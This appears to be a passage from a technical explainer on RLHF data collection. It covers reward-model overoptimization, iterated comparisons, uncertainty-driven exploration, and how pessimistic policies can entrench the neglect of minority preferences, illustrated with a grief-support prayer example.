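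One partial solution is to make the models' predictions differ until data bring them together. In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) attach 100 small networks to one language model and add a different fixed, random network to each. In the linear version of the grief example, this would be like giving each model its own random starting value of b. Secular comparisons would not change those values, so the models would continue to score prayers differently. The method works only if the shared language model represents religiosity in a form that the small networks can use.

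### Fresh comparisons from the current policy

A developer can instead have annotators judge the responses the policy now writes. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, tested four rounds of this. In each round, they used a gold model to label responses from the latest policy, then trained a new reward model and policy. In the first round, the gold score fell below zero once the KL divergence passed about 200. By the fourth, it stayed positive even at high divergences, though some overoptimization remained. Most of the improvement came in the first three rounds.

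Training the reward model on the comparisons from all rounds worked best. With the smaller of two reward model sizes, averaging the reward models from different rounds gave no significant gain over using the latest one. Ensembles were more useful with larger reward models. Restarting the policy from the original model each round was most reliable, because policies that had already overoptimized were hard to repair. All the models were small, and the policy had 410 million parameters.

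Asghari and colleagues update the reward model and policy after every 64 choices. For each prompt, the current policy generates 16 responses, and the researchers collect a choice between the pair on which the 100 networks' predicted choice probabilities vary most. A separate reward model, based on Gemini 1.5 Pro, made all the choices. With a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model, fewer than 20,000 choices gave the same win rate as 200,000 choices between responses from the starting model. The researchers predict that a million choices would match a billion between the starting model's responses, but this extrapolates far beyond their data.

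Optimistic methods favor responses that could plausibly have a high reward. In *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, Li and Yan (2025) prove that these methods can keep collecting new comparisons that do little to resolve the most important differences in reward, and that losses can then accumulate at a steady rate for an exponentially long time. Li and Yan instead choose comparisons that reduce uncertainty about the differences most relevant to improving the policy.

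### How caution can entrench an omission

Pessimism favors responses that annotators have compared many times, so it can keep the developer from discovering that people want something else. Suppose the starting model offers a prayer in 1% of its replies, so 1,000 comparisons include about 20 between a religious reply and a secular one. If these votes split evenly, the estimate of b is 0, with a standard error of about 0.45 and a lower 95% bound of −0.9. A pessimistic policy with β = 0.5 then offers a prayer in only 0.17% of its replies. The next 1,000 comparisons, sampled from this policy, include only three or four between a religious reply and a secular one.

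The votes gave no evidence against prayer, but the policy has nearly stopped suggesting it and so now produces little data that could change the estimate. Minorities are especially likely to face this problem if the starting model seldom writes the replies they prefer. The estimated rewards of those replies have larger standard errors, so a pessimistic rule penalizes them more than other replies with the same estimated reward.

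*Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Zhang, 2026) describes a related failure, in which a policy moves away too early from little-explored responses that may be valuable. Zhang's remedy is to give uncertain responses a bonus during data collection. There is little direct evidence about minority preferences. The experiments by Gao, Wolf, Asghari, Aouad and their colleagues used one gold reward to represent everyone's preferences, so they could not have detected problems with minority preferences.

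### Choosing what to do where data are missing

Staying close to the compared responses suits uses in which the starting model is already acceptable and a bad reply could do serious harm. The developer gives up some improvements, including replies that are probably better. Staying close is also a poor long-term strategy if the developer never collects comparisons outside the range already covered.

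Of these options, only new comparisons reduce the uncertainty. Zhu and colleagues note that their analysis supports asking about pairs whose features differ in ways that past comparisons cover poorly, such as a religious reply and a secular one. The developer can use optimism to collect data and pessimism to choose the policy that users get, so that annotators can judge experimental responses before users see them.

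When new data are too expensive or slow to collect, the developer can report bounds. If b lies between −3 and 3, offering a prayer in a share q of replies changes the average reward by between −3q and +3q. A policy that maximizes the worst possible reward never offers a prayer. A policy that minimizes the largest possible regret offers one half the time, which limits the regret to 1.5. The comparisons support both policies equally, so choosing between them is a decision about risk that someone should make openly, instead of hiding it behind a single score of 0 for prayer.

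The assistant can also ask the user whether a religious reply would be welcome. In the grief example, offering a prayer to everyone and offering it to no one give the same average reward. Offering it only to the half with b = +2 raises the average by 1, as much as two extra units of detail in every reply. Asking is therefore worthwhile if the question itself lowers the average reward by less than 1. The developer can't calculate the gain from asking with secular comparisons alone, but a small trial could measure how many users say yes and how many find the question unwelcome.
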